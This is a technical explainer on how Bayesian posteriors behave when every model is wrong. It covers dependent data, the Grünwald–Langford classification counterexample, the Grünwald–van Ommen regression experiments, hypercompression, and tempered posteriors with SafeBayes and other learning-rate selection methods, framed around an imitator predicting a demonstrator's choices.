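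The two coins cannot represent streaks. Their log odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, so they still grow by 0.277 nats per choice on average. But the record is less informative, because a long streak of tails is common even for someone who usually chooses heads. Over long records, the variance of the number of heads is nine times as large as with independent choices. After 50 choices, the 0.2 coin is ahead in more than a quarter of records, rather than the 6% expected with independent choices.

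The posterior does not account for this. Suppose the class contains every coin from 0 to 1. The posterior narrows around 0.6 as quickly as it would with independent choices, so it is only a third as wide as it should be. A 95% credible interval then contains 0.6 in about 49% of long records. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) gives a general version of the theorem that also applies to dependent observations.

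Shalizi proved that the posterior can still settle on the closest models when the data have complicated dependencies and every model is wrong. The closest models are those with the lowest divergence rate, which is the KL divergence over a whole record divided by the record's length, in the limit of long records. For the streaky demonstrator, this rate is 0.464 nats per choice for the 0.8 coin and 0.741 for the 0.2 coin. Both are 0.359 higher than with independent choices, because a predictor that took the streaks into account could do that much better. The difference between them is still 0.277, so the log odds grow at the same rate as with independent choices and don't reveal the extra error.

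The main assumption, which takes the place of the law of large numbers, is that each model's extra log loss relative to the true process, averaged over the record so far, converges to that model's divergence rate with probability one. At least some models with positive prior weight must have a finite rate. If the class is infinite, the prior must also give very little weight to models whose averages converge slowly, and how little depends on how wrong the best models are. Nobody can check this last condition from the prior alone, because it also depends on the unknown true process. It holds automatically in a finite class.

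Under these assumptions, the log posterior odds between two models grow at a rate equal to the difference between their divergence rates, as in the independent case. Any set of models whose divergence rates all exceed the smallest rate by at least some fixed amount loses all its posterior weight in the limit.

Shalizi also states that the error of each late forecast, measured by squared Hellinger distance, is at most the smallest divergence rate in the class. The squared distance is the sum, over the possible choices, of the squared difference between the square roots of the forecast and true probabilities. The bound is correct for independent data, but the streaky demonstrator is a counterexample for dependent data. After a tails choice, the true probability of heads is 0.12, while the mixture's forecast approaches 0.8. The squared distance is 0.54, above the bound of 0.46. The proof treats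 the divergence rate as a bound on the error at every step, but the rate is an average over time. The bound holds for the average error, which is 0.24 here. Even a small divergence rate therefore allows large errors in rare situations.

An infinite class can also lack a closest model. In another of Shalizi's examples, a binary process produces 1s only in runs of even length, separated by runs of 0s of any length. The class contains all finite-memory models that give every outcome a positive probability. Each of them is wrong, because a run of 1s can be longer than any fixed memory, but longer memories give better approximations. The posterior keeps moving toward longer memories and never settles, while the average error of the forecasts goes to zero. Every model in the class still gives positive probability to a single 1 between two 0s, which the process never produces.

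McGoff, Mukherjee and Nobel (2019), in *Gibbs Posterior Convergence and the Thermodynamic Formalism*, later studied models with long-range dependence, including finite-memory models of any length. They show that a generalized posterior, which can use a loss other than log loss, concentrates around the solutions of an optimization problem that compares the models with the observed process.

### When habits change

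All these results require the long-run averages to converge. Shalizi finds it hard to see how Bayesian updating could succeed if a model's past likelihood were no guide to its future performance. When a person changes jobs or stops drinking, a model that predicted their behavior well before may predict it poorly afterward.

Suppose the demonstrator chooses heads with probability 0.6 for 1,000 independent choices, which gives the 0.8 coin log odds of about 277 nats. The probability then drops to 0.2, so the 0.2 coin is exactly right. Starting from even odds, the 0.2 coin would reach 99% of the weight in about six choices. But each choice moves the log odds by only 0.83 nats on average, so they take about 333 choices to fall from 277 nats to even. Until then, the mixture forecasts heads with a probability close to 0.8.

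The mixture takes even longer to adjust to a smaller change. If the probability drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the log odds fall as slowly as they rose, and the mixture needs another 1,000 choices to reverse its preference. If the old habit lasted ten years, the new one must also last ten years before that happens. The regret guarantee doesn't prevent this delay, because it compares the mixture only with the best single coin for the whole record, and even that coin is wrong much of the time.

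The two coins' posterior depends on the whole record, with old choices counting as much as recent ones. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) proves a related result for learners whose own actions affect the data they observe. At any late time, the posterior concentrates on models that are close to the best for the frequencies of actions so far. The posterior settles on one model if those frequencies settle and that model is then strictly best, but the weight can keep shifting if the frequencies do. A model can also be best at every stage without receiving all the weight, if its advantage shrinks too fast.

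If a person switches between habits at random, at a stable average rate, the long-run averages can still converge. The posterior then settles on the model closest to the whole pattern, though that model may fit none of the individual habits well. If the person adopts one of several ways of life and keeps it forever, the averages converge to values that depend on which one they adopted. Shalizi notes that the theory extends to this case, with a separate limit for each way of life. If the changes follow no stable pattern, there may be no limit.

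The delay in the coin example occurs because both models treat the probability of heads as fixed forever. Suppose the designer adds a model that starts with the 0.8 coin and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing coins before each choice. Over the 1,333 choices above, this model loses at most about 8 nats more than a predictor given the exact time to switch from the 0.8 coin to the 0.2 coin. The original mixture loses about 277 nats more than that predictor.

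## When the posterior does not settle on the closest model

The convergence theorems guarantee that the posterior finds the best available model even when every model is wrong, but only for classes that meet their conditions. People who use Bayesian methods often leave out this restriction. A theorem about classification and an experiment with ordinary linear regression show that the posterior can fail to find the best model when a class does not meet the conditions.

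### One good classifier and infinitely many bad ones

A classifier takes a list of features and predicts one of two labels, which can stand for a demonstrator's two options. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem with infinitely many yes-or-no features and one classifier for each. Each classifier outputs the value of its own feature.

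Bayes' rule needs probabilities, but a classifier gives only a prediction. Grünwald and Langford therefore turn each classifier into a family of models that assign probability 1 − θ to its prediction and θ to the other label. The error rate θ is unknown and has its own prior, but within each model it is the same for every input. When they asked three professed Bayesians how to handle the problem, all three chose this conversion.

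A fair coin determines the true label. In one version of the problem, 60% of the examples are hard and 40% are easy:

- On an easy example, every bad classifier predicts the right label.
- On a hard example, each bad classifier is right with probability one half, independently of the others.
- The good classifier is wrong 20% of the time on both kinds of example.

Each bad classifier is therefore wrong on 30% of all examples. The good classifier, with θ set to 0.2, is the closest model in KL divergence. Even if the designer gives the good classifier almost all of the prior weight, the posterior weight will still shift away from it.

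### Why some bad classifier always has a perfect record

After 1,000 examples, about 600 have been hard. The chance that a particular bad classifier got all the hard ones right is one in 2⁶⁰⁰. But the class contains infinitely many bad classifiers that guess independently, so at least one of the first few times 2⁶⁰⁰ of them has almost certainly made no mistakes.

This lucky classifier also needs enough prior weight. The theorem uses priors that fall off roughly like 1/k along the list of classifiers, so a classifier near position 2⁶⁰⁰ has a prior weight of about 1/2⁶⁰⁰, which is a penalty of 600 × ln 2, or about 416 nats. It loses almost nothing on the sample, so its total stays near 416 nats. The good classifier has no such penalty, but its 200 mistakes give it a total log loss of about 500 nats, even with the best value of θ.

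The lucky classifier is therefore ahead by about 84 nats. Smaller terms in the priors reduce this lead by perhaps 20 nats, leaving odds of more than 10²⁷ to one in its favor.

This bad classifier succeeded by chance, so it soon makes mistakes on new hard examples. By then, another bad classifier farther down the list has a perfect record on the longer sample. The favored classifier keeps changing, and the lead over the good one grows by about 84 nats with every thousand examples.

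### How large the error can become

The same argument works whenever the handicap grows more slowly than the good classifier's log loss. If the good classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the favored bad classifier can be wrong almost 36% of the time, however large the sample. This is the widest gap the construction allows.

Grünwald and Langford prove the 36% figure for a predictor that uses only the most probable classifier and for a form of minimum description length (MDL), which picks the classifier giving the shortest description of the data. For the full mixture, which averages all the forecasts, they prove error rates up to 25.9% and strongly suspect that 36% is possible. The 2004 version of their paper gave 36% for the mixture too, but only sketched the proof.

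The regret guarantee does limit how often the mixture can be wrong. Whenever the mixture predicts the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that example is at least 0.69 nats. In the long run, its average log loss is at most the good classifier's 0.50 nats per example, so its error rate cannot stay above 0.50/0.69, or 72%. This limit holds for any class and prior in which the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, but it is weak, since guessing by coin toss is wrong only 50% of the time.

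The result depends on how fast the prior falls off. If the prior falls like 1/k² and the good classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the proof no longer shows that the posterior can favor a worse one. If the good classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the proof still shows that the favored classifier can be wrong 7% of the time. The failure can last forever only in an infinite class. With n classifiers, the analysis implies that Bayes can do poorly until the number of examples reaches about log₂ n. That delay could still matter, because a class with one classifier for every subset of 300 database columns has 2³⁰⁰ members, and Bayes could do poorly on it until it has seen about 300 examples.

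The data and the prior contain enough information to find the good classifier. Grünwald and Langford prove this with a rule that picks the classifier with the lowest value of:

error rate on the sample + √((ln(1/prior weight) + ln m) / 2m)

Here m is the number of examples. After 1,000 examples, the lucky classifier scores about 0.47, even though it makes no errors on the sample. If the good classifier has half the prior weight, it scores about 0.26, so the rule chooses it. The rule eventually predicts about as well as the best classifier on every problem of this kind.

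Statisticians already knew of cases in which Bayes fails even though the model class contains the truth. The best-known cases require a prior that puts extremely little weight near the truth. In Grünwald and Langford's problem, Bayes can fail even when the prior strongly favors the closest model and that model's KL divergence from the truth is arbitrarily small but nonzero.

Several people objected that the problem is unnatural. Grünwald and Langford agree that nobody is likely to meet it in practice, but argue that related failures could occur in more realistic settings. In one variation, no method could find a better classifier than the good one, which is wrong only on hard examples. The posterior still moves away from it, even though the model's only false assumption is that the error rate is the same everywhere.

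### A regression with half its points at zero

Grünwald and van Ommen tested the same false assumption in linear regression, a much more common method. Each model predicts a number, such as how much a demonstrator spends, as a weighted sum of the first few predictors plus normally distributed noise with the same variance for every input. The class allows up to 50 predictors. The prior favors smaller models, but a uniform prior over model sizes gave indistinguishable results.

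The true average outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four predictors. In the control runs, the noise has a variance of 1/40 everywhere, so the model class contains the true distribution. In the misspecified runs, each point depends on a coin toss. On heads, the outcome and all the predictors are exactly zero. On tails, the outcome follows the formula, with a noise variance of 1/20.

The average noise variance is still 1/40, and the class still contains an excellent model, with four predictors, each weighted 0.1, and a variance of 1/40. This model predicts the right average outcome for every input, has the lowest possible squared error, and has a variance equal to its average squared error. It is also the closest model in KL divergence. The points at zero look harmless because they lie exactly where this model predicts.

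Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. The threefold difference mentioned earlier was between a squared error of about 0.075 for the mixture and 0.025 for the best model, and it lasted for roughly the first 100 observations. Predicting zero every time would have given an error of 0.045, so during that period the mixture did worse than a rule that ignores the predictors.

The posterior also did not settle on the four-predictor model, and its weight moved to larger and larger models as data arrived. In a variant with polynomials, the true average outcome was always zero, so the best model needed no polynomial terms. After 50 observations, the most probable model had about 50 terms, the maximum the class allowed.

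They measured overconfidence by dividing the mixture's actual expected squared error by the squared error its own forecasts implied. This ratio is exactly 1 for the best model but was above 1 for the mixture, so a user who relied on the mixture's stated uncertainty would have expected smaller errors than occurred.

In the control runs, ordinary Bayes did very well on all three measures, and raising the limit from 50 predictors to 100 made almost no difference. In the misspecified runs, the mixture eventually recovered, but it needed far more data to reach a given accuracy with a limit of 100 than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with no limit the mixture would never recover. They have not proved this, since an experiment can only use finite classes and samples.

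A single model with all 50 predictors gave a similar result, so averaging over model sizes did not cause the problem. The common model selection methods AIC, BIC and cross-validation also did badly on these data, while a form of Bayes with a learning rate below 1 did well.

The failure does not depend on every detail of the set-up, which Grünwald and van Ommen call "evilly chosen". It persisted with several kinds of predictors and, on a smaller scale, when the points at zero had a little variance. One commonly recommended prior worked well at first, then failed dramatically when they increased the share of easy points. They also cite work by De Heide in which Bayes with a lower learning rate substantially outperformed ordinary Bayes on several real data sets. This suggests that the problem can arise outside experiments built to produce it.

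### How poor models predict well together

Each model in the regression class has the same variance for every input, but the variance of their mixture changes with the input. At the easy points, where all the predictors are zero, the models' weights have no effect, so the models make nearly the same forecast and the mixture is narrow. Elsewhere their forecasts differ more, which makes the mixture wider.

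Suppose the mixture's variance at the easy points is 1/400, a tenth of the best model's. This lowers its log loss by 1.15 nats at each one. Elsewhere, suppose it has the best model's variance but twice its squared error, which raises its log loss by 1 nat at each point. Half the points are easy, so the mixture's average log loss is about 0.08 nats per observation lower than the best model's, although its squared error is twice as high.

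Single models in this mixture can predict very badly. A model with a variance of 1/400 everywhere loses about 3.3 nats more per observation than the best model, even if its weights are exactly right. Grünwald and van Ommen also measured the average log loss of forecasts from single models drawn at random from the posterior. In the run they examined, it was very poor until about the hundredth observation, while the mixture's was excellent.

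The posterior favors such models because they fit past data closely. A model with 50 adjustable weights can pass through about 50 points, in addition to the points at zero, which it fits whatever its weights are. Up to about 100 observations, a large model can therefore fit nearly all the data, which makes a tiny variance look right. This probably explains why the mixture's advantage ended near the hundredth observation, and why recovery took longer with 100 predictors.

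The bad classifiers combine in the same way. They agree on easy examples and split evenly on hard ones. With θ near zero, an equal average of very many of them gives the right label a probability near one on easy examples and each label a probability of about one half on hard ones. Its log loss is about 0.6 × 0.69, or 0.42 nats per example, compared with 0.50 for the good classifier.

### Hypercompression

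Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the mixture's total log loss on a record is lower than the closest model's. The name comes from data compression, where log loss corresponds to the length of the compressed data. The closest model here is the one closest to the true process, not the best model in hindsight, which the mixture can never beat.

A large lead of this kind is very unlikely if the closest model is exactly right. To see why, take any model in the class, suppose that it generates the data, and consider the ratio of the mixture's probability for the whole sequence to the model's. The ratio's expected value is a sum over all the sequences that the model can generate:

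sum of model(sequence) × mixture(sequence) ÷ model(sequence) = sum of mixture(sequence) ≤ 1

By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has a probability of at most e⁻ᴷ of reaching eᴷ. The ratio reaches eᴷ when the mixture's total log loss is K nats lower than the model's, so:

probability that the mixture beats the true model by at least K nats ≤ e⁻ᴷ

The same proof works with densities and integrals for continuous outcomes. The probability of a lead of 3 nats is at most 5%, and that of a lead of 30 nats is below one in ten trillion.

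If the regression class had contained the truth, the closest model would have been the true process, and this bound would have applied to it. In one of the misspecified runs, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the closest model near the ninetieth observation. Under the bound, such a lead has a probability below e⁻³⁰, so it is overwhelming evidence that the class did not contain the truth.

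Hypercompression also implies that the posterior has not settled on the closest model, because the more the mixture outperforms that model, the less posterior weight the model has. The mixture's log loss minus a model's log loss equals ln(posterior weight ÷ prior weight) for that model. So if the mixture leads the closest model by 30 nats, that model's posterior weight has fallen to e⁻³⁰ of its prior weight. For models with adjustable parameters, the same holds for the posterior and prior densities at the closest parameter values.

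Barron's bound does not rule out this failure, because it does not limit how far the mixture's log loss can fall below the closest model's. A low log loss can mean that the posterior has settled near the closest model, or on poor models whose average predicts better than that model does.

### Benign and bad misspecification

Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad if some weighted average of the models (a point in their convex hull) is closer to the truth than the closest single model, and benign if none is. For independent data and a prior with enough weight near the closest model, the posterior can fail to settle there only if the misspecification is bad. This is because, for the posterior not to settle, the mixture has to keep predicting better than the closest model, which no mixture can do when the misspecification is benign.

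Bad misspecification does not always lead to failure. In the earlier example of two coins and a true probability of 0.6, the misspecification is bad, yet the posterior still settles on the closer coin. If the true probability of heads were 0.9, the misspecification would be benign, because no average of the two coins would predict better than the 0.8 coin. In the classification problem, new lucky classifiers keep replacing the old ones, so the mixture remains a useful average forever.

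A convex class contains all the averages of its members, so its misspecification is always benign. Convexity here concerns the probability distributions, so linear regression is not convex even though the average of two straight lines is a straight line. For example, the average of two bell curves with different centers can have two peaks, and no model in the regression class has that shape.

Adding all the averages to the class can cause a different problem. Grünwald and Langford describe a case with three classifiers. On each example, one of them, chosen at random, is right. The other two agree with each other and are right half the time, so each classifier is wrong on a third of the examples.

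In the enlarged class, the closest model to the truth is the equal average of the three classifiers, with θ at zero. Half the time all three agree and are right, so the average has zero log loss. Otherwise only one is right, and the average gives the right label a probability of 1/3, for a loss of 1.10 nats. Its average log loss is 0.55 nats, compared with 0.64 for the best model of any single classifier. But a predictor that picks the label with the higher probability under the average is wrong whenever the classifiers disagree, which is half the time, while a single classifier is wrong a third of the time.

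Existing theorems suggest that the posterior would settle on this average. Enlarging the class would then make the posterior concentrate on the closest model, but that model would classify worse than any of the original three. In the original class, the model with the lowest log loss also made the fewest errors, which is no longer true once the averages are added.

### What this means for an imitator

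In the longer 2014 version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen say that ordinary Bayes is "just fine" if log loss is the only concern. The harm appears when someone uses the forecasts for another purpose, such as minimizing squared error or estimating how large the errors will be.

An imitator samples its action from the forecast, so log loss is close to the right measure of its performance. Suppose the label in the classification problem with 60% hard examples is the demonstrator's choice. An imitator that samples from the average of the bad classifiers matches the demonstrator's choice 70% of the time. One that samples from the good classifier's model matches it 68% of the time, because it departs from the good classifier's prediction a fifth of the time, even on easy examples. The KL divergences are 0.12 nats for the average and 0.20 nats for the good classifier's model. By this measure,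 the mixture is the better imitator even though its posterior has moved away from the best model.

If the system always takes the more likely option instead of sampling, the order reverses. The average of the bad classifiers still matches the demonstrator 70% of the time, while the good classifier matches 80%.

The worst option is to save computation by keeping only the most probable model. After 1,000 examples, that model uses a classifier that has made no errors by luck, and its estimated error rate is about one in a thousand. It will be wrong on 30% of future examples, and each error adds about 6.9 nats to the log loss. Its average log loss is about 2.1 nats per example, which is four times that of the good classifier and five times that of the average over many bad classifiers.

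## Tempered posteriors and the Safe Bayesian algorithm

Lucky models can take over a posterior because ordinary Bayes counts every nat of log loss in full, even when no model in the class is right. Tempering makes the data count for less. The predictor raises each model's likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior weight:

tempered weight = prior weight × likelihood^η, rescaled so that all the weights sum to one

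The tempered posterior equals the ordinary Bayesian posterior when η = 1 and the prior when η = 0. For η between 0 and 1, if one model's log likelihood exceeds another's by one nat, the log odds in its favor rise by only η nats. The prior odds are not scaled by η.

In the coffee example, the prior weights were 0.8 on the coffee model and 0.2 on the coin model, and the demonstrator drank tea on the first morning. With η = 1/2, the unnormalized weights become 0.8 × √0.1 = 0.25 and 0.2 × √0.5 = 0.14. The coffee model's weight falls to 0.64, compared with 0.44 under η = 1, and the forecast of coffee for the second morning is 0.76 instead of 0.68.

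### Bayes' rule as a trade-off

*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) justifies raising a likelihood to a power, which can look arbitrary, without requiring any model to be true. It scores each choice of new weights by the sum of two terms: the models' log loss on the data, averaged with the new weights, and the KL divergence of the new weights from the prior weights. Bayes' rule gives the weights with the lowest sum.

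Here are the costs of four possible sets of weights after the first cup of tea:

| Weights (coffee model, coin model) | Average log loss | KL divergence from the prior | Total | Total with the divergence doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20 (the prior) | 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.64, 0.36 (η = 1/2) | 1.73 | 0.07 | 1.79 | 1.86 |
| 0.44, 0.56 (η = 1) | 1.41 | 0.31 | 1.71 | 2.02 |
| 0, 1 (coin model only) | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 3.91 |

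The ordinary posterior is the distribution over models that minimizes the expected log loss on the data plus the KL divergence from the prior. A tempered posterior with learning rate η minimizes the same sum with the divergence divided by η, so at η = 1/2 the divergence counts double.

For ordinary Bayes, the proof takes one line of algebra, which shows that the objective for any weights equals their KL divergence from the Bayes weights plus a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. That divergence is zero for the Bayes weights and positive for any others, so the Bayes weights minimize the objective.

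Bissiri and colleagues use KL divergence because they want updating to be coherent, meaning that two observations should lead to the same weights whether the predictor processes them together or one after the other. They prove that, within a broad family of divergences, only KL divergence has this property.

Every fixed learning rate η is coherent, so coherence does not determine which one to use. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) explains that multiplying every loss by the same constant leaves the best model unchanged, so the definition of the best model cannot determine the scale of the losses. If one of the models is true, its probabilities determine the scale and η is 1. Otherwise, the designer needs another way to choose η.

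### How low the learning rate must be

A learning rate is low enough if the following holds for every model in the class, with the average taken over choices from the true process:

average of (model's probability ÷ closest model's probability)^η ≤ 1

*Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2019) calls this the central condition. The critical rate is the highest η that satisfies it. If the class contains the truth (the realizable case), the closest model is the truth, and at η = 1 the average is the sum of the other model's probabilities, which is 1. Ordinary Bayes therefore always satisfies the condition in this case.

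The condition makes it unlikely that a bad model will fit much better than the closest model by chance. If choices are independent, the average of the ratio over a whole record is the product of the averages for each choice. Each of these is at most 1, so the product is too. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a given model's tempered likelihood reaches e^L times the closest model's is then at most e^(−L). The same bound holds for ordinary Bayes when its model class is correct.

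Take the two coins that land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. If the true probability is 0.8, the 0.8 coin is exactly right, and the critical rate is 1. If the true probability is 0.6, the 0.8 coin is still the closest model. The ratio of the 0.2 coin's probability to the 0.8 coin's is 1/4 for heads and 4 for tails, so the condition is:

0.6 ÷ 4^η + 0.4 × 4^η ≤ 1

The left side equals 1 when 4^η is 1 or 1.5, and is below 1 in between. The critical rate is therefore ln 1.5 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.29. It falls toward zero as the true probability approaches one half, where the coins predict equally well. If the true probability is 0.9, the critical rate is about 1.58, well above the rate of 1 that ordinary Bayes uses.

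At the critical rate of 0.29, each heads multiplies the odds for the 0.8 coin by 1.5 instead of 4. After 100 tosses with 20 more heads than tails, the tempered odds are about 3,300 to one, compared with a trillion to one under ordinary Bayes. Ordinary Bayes would give the same odds as the tempered version if the class held a 0.6 coin and a 0.4 coin, and that class would contain the truth. Wu and Martin describe the general version of this idea, from Grünwald and van Ommen, that a low enough learning rate gives the same posterior as ordinary Bayes on a hypothetical class in which the truth replaces the closest model.

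A learning rate above the critical rate can lead to failure, but it does not always. Ordinary Bayes uses more than three times the critical rate here, and its posterior still settles on the 0.8 coin. In any finite class with a single closest model, the posterior settles on that model at every positive learning rate, because tempering changes how fast the log odds grow but not which model they come to favor.

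Infinite classes are more dangerous. In the earlier classification problem, after 1,000 examples, the good classifier had lost about 500 nats, while a lucky bad classifier had almost no log loss and a prior penalty of about 416 nats. With η = 1/2, the good classifier's loss counts as 250 nats, but the lucky classifier's penalty stays at 416 because it comes from the prior. The good classifier is now ahead by about 166 nats. Less lucky bad classifiers come closer, but they stay behind too.

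De Heide and colleagues quote a theorem by Grünwald and Mehta that covers every learning rate η below a rate c that satisfies the central condition. The theorem gives an upper bound on the expected squared distance between the closest model and a model drawn from the tempered posterior, using a distance designed for misspecified classes. The bound is η/(c − η) times a complexity term, which is the minimum total from the trade-off above, per observation, minus the closest model's average loss. The factor η/(c − η) is 1 when η is half of c and grows without limit as η approaches c.

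This is useful only if some positive rate satisfies the condition and the complexity term shrinks. De Heide and colleagues prove both for generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. The noise can be badly misspecified, as long as extreme outcomes are exponentially rare. With d parameters and n observations, the complexity term shrinks about as fast as (d ln n)/n.

### SafeBayes, step by step

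The critical rate depends on the true process, which the designer does not know. Grünwald's Safe Bayesian algorithm, or SafeBayes, estimates a suitable rate from the record:

1. Choose a grid of learning rates. Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment used 25 rates, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the record in order. Before each choice, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier choices only.
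3. Calculate every model's log loss on the next choice, average these losses using the tempered weights, and add the result to a running total for that rate.
4. Select the rate with the lowest total, or the largest such rate if several tie.

The predictor then uses the tempered posterior with the selected rate.

In the third step, SafeBayes takes the logarithm of each model's probability and then averages, whereas the usual way of scoring a forecast averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. Suppose the two coins have equal weights and the next toss is heads. The averaged forecast gives heads a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. SafeBayes averages the coins' separate losses, 0.22 and 1.61, to get 0.92. If one coin had nearly all the weight, the two scores would be almost equal.

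The difference between the scores is the mixability gap. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the models with any weight gave the same probability to what happened. A large total gap over a long record shows that the posterior was often spread over models that gave different probabilities to what happened.

Ordinary scoring can favor a posterior that spreads its weight over several poor models, because their average can be a good forecast. SafeBayes instead averages the losses of the individual models. No single model has a lower expected loss than the closest one, so a mix of poor models cannot beat it in expectation. A learning rate gets a low score only if its posterior puts most of the weight on models that predict well on their own.

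In the classification problem, ordinary scoring favors the average of many bad but lucky classifiers over the good classifier. SafeBayes scores the classifiers individually, which favors the good one because the others predict badly on their own.

### Why the usual Bayesian choice of η fails

A Bayesian would normally treat η as another unknown. The predictor could choose the η with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability the mixture gave to the whole record, one forecast at a time. But the ordinary score is minus the logarithm of that probability, so hypercompression can give the failing posterior a high marginal likelihood. Grünwald and van Ommen found that this method tends to select values of η close to 1 and does not improve the predictions.

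*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) notes that giving η a prior of its own can fail dramatically when all the models are wrong. In one of Grünwald and van Ommen's regression settings, 1/η plays the same role as the penalty on large coefficients in ridge regression. Choosing that penalty by marginal likelihood made it far too weak. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, worked well when they scored it by squared error and "terribly" when they scored it by log loss.

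### What SafeBayes guarantees

Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes can find the closest model in a misspecified class. Grünwald and van Ommen state the theorem for independent draws from one distribution, with two further conditions:

- **Bounded ratios.** There is a fixed number v such that no model ever gives an outcome more than v times the probability that another model gives it.
- **Prior mass.** The prior gives enough weight to models near the closest one.

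The theorem concerns the time-averaged posterior, the average of all the posteriors computed so far at the selected rate. For any positive margin, the weight it puts on models whose KL divergence exceeds the smallest by that margin goes to zero with probability one. In several settings, a suitable prior makes this convergence as fast as any method can achieve.

The first condition is strong. The two coins satisfy it with v = 4, but bell curves do not, because the ratio between two of them can grow without limit far from their centers. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the regression experiment. If a demonstrator has a finite set of options, a designer can satisfy the condition by ensuring that every model assigns each option at least some minimum probability.

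Grünwald and van Ommen consider the time-averaging awkward and suspect that only the proof technique requires it. In their experiments, averaging made SafeBayes's results smoother but not necessarily better.

### Results in regression

In the misspecified regression runs, SafeBayes quickly selected the correct four-predictor model and had a far lower squared error than ordinary Bayes. At 100 observations, it chose a rate near 0.4 in most runs. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control runs to reach the same accuracy. A good method could not do much better, because half the points were identical and provided little information. Raising the limit from 50 predictors to 100 hardly changed the results.

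In the control runs, where the class contained the truth, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes, except in one experiment with a fixed set of 50 predictors, where it surprised the researchers by doing better. Follow-up runs suggested that the prior implied much larger coefficients than the true ones. When the researchers drew the true coefficients from the prior instead, ordinary Bayes did at least as well as any other method.

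The versions of SafeBayes don't all work equally well. The original averages the losses of many models, while one alternative scores a single model with the posterior's average parameter values. The alternative often had a lower squared error but overestimated its errors. For models with a fixed noise variance, the original was sometimes worse than ordinary Bayes.

De Heide and colleagues found a similar failure with the Bayesian lasso, whose prior favors small coefficients. That prior had prevented the failure in Grünwald and van Ommen's design, but it did not when the predictors were sine and cosine curves. With 50 observations, ordinary Bayes fitted the noise, while a learning rate of 0.25 gave excellent results. At that rate, the variance of the mixture's forecast was almost the same for every input, as it is for each model in the class.

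### When tempering hardly changes the forecast

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that tempering has little effect on forecasts once the sample is moderately large, whether or not the class contains the truth. The proof makes two main assumptions. First, models with similar parameters make similar forecasts. Second, as the sample grows, the tempered posterior concentrates near the best parameter value, and the value that best fits the observed data approaches that same value.

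Under these assumptions, the mixture's forecast approaches the best-fitting model's forecast at every learning rate η in any fixed range that excludes zero and infinity. This also holds when η shrinks toward zero, as long as η times the number of observations keeps growing.

The two coins show why. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.6 and the coins start with equal weights. In typical records, the forecasts of heads are:

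| Tosses | Heads minus tails | η = 1 | η = 0.29 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

After 1,000 tosses the three rates give the same wrong forecast. McLatchie and colleagues point out that the closest model in a misspecified class is not calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match the true frequencies. The tempered forecast approaches that model, so it isn't calibrated either. Tempering also can't add a pattern that no model in the class contains. If the demonstrator alternates between tea and coffee, no weighted average of the coffee model and the coin model predicts better than the coin model alone.

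The theorem is consistent with the regression results because it assumes the posterior has already concentrated. In the regression experiment, ordinary Bayes predicted badly during roughly the first 100 observations, before its posterior had concentrated. A hundred observations are plenty for estimating the center of one bell curve but few for a class with up to 50 predictors. In the infinite classification problem, the ordinary posterior never concentrates near the closest model, so the assumption fails at every sample size.

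McLatchie and colleagues agree that tempering can help in small samples. The learning rate affected their forecasts in some simulated records even with 100 observations of a yes-or-no outcome. They don't know whether the result extends to all hierarchical models. Their assumptions never hold for Bayesian neural networks, which average over many settings of a network's weights.

### Choosing the rate to get the uncertainty right

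Even when tempering hardly changes the forecasts, it changes the width of the posterior over parameters, and many newer methods use that width to choose η. As before, V is the curvature of the expected log loss and J is the variance of the log loss's slope. The tempered posterior has a variance of about 1/(nηV), while the best-fitting value has a variance of about J/(nV²) across records. The two variances match when η = V/J.

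In the earlier example of bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and data with a standard deviation of 2, V is 1, J is 4 and the matching rate is 1/4. At that rate, the 95% credible interval contains the true center in about 95% of records instead of 67%. The critical rate is also 1/4 here.

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other methods. One matches the expected amount of information gained from the data, and another matches the posterior to a bootstrap, which refits the model to randomly reweighted data. The third, by Syring and Martin, uses the bootstrap to adjust η until credible intervals contain the best parameter value as often as they should. This method gave the most reliable intervals across sample sizes and degrees of misspecification. In some examples, the model was so wrong that no method worked well.

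Syring and Martin's bootstrap method requires a lot of computation. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (Tanaka, 2026) presents a faster method, which estimates how much the posterior average would vary between records from its sensitivity to the weight of each observation. It sets η from one trial posterior, so it usually takes two fits. In Tanaka's simulations, the bootstrap method needed a median of about 1,000 to 10,000, depending on the design and sample size. The faster method's 95% intervals generally had coverage near 95%, though coverage was too low in some smaller samples.

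One learning rate cannot correct every quantity in a model. A model of spending might need one rate for a person's average spending and another for the effect of payday. Tanaka's method therefore selects η for one quantity at a time. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) instead matches whole distributions, with weights that determine which parameters matter most. Tanaka shows that suitable weights give the same target rate.

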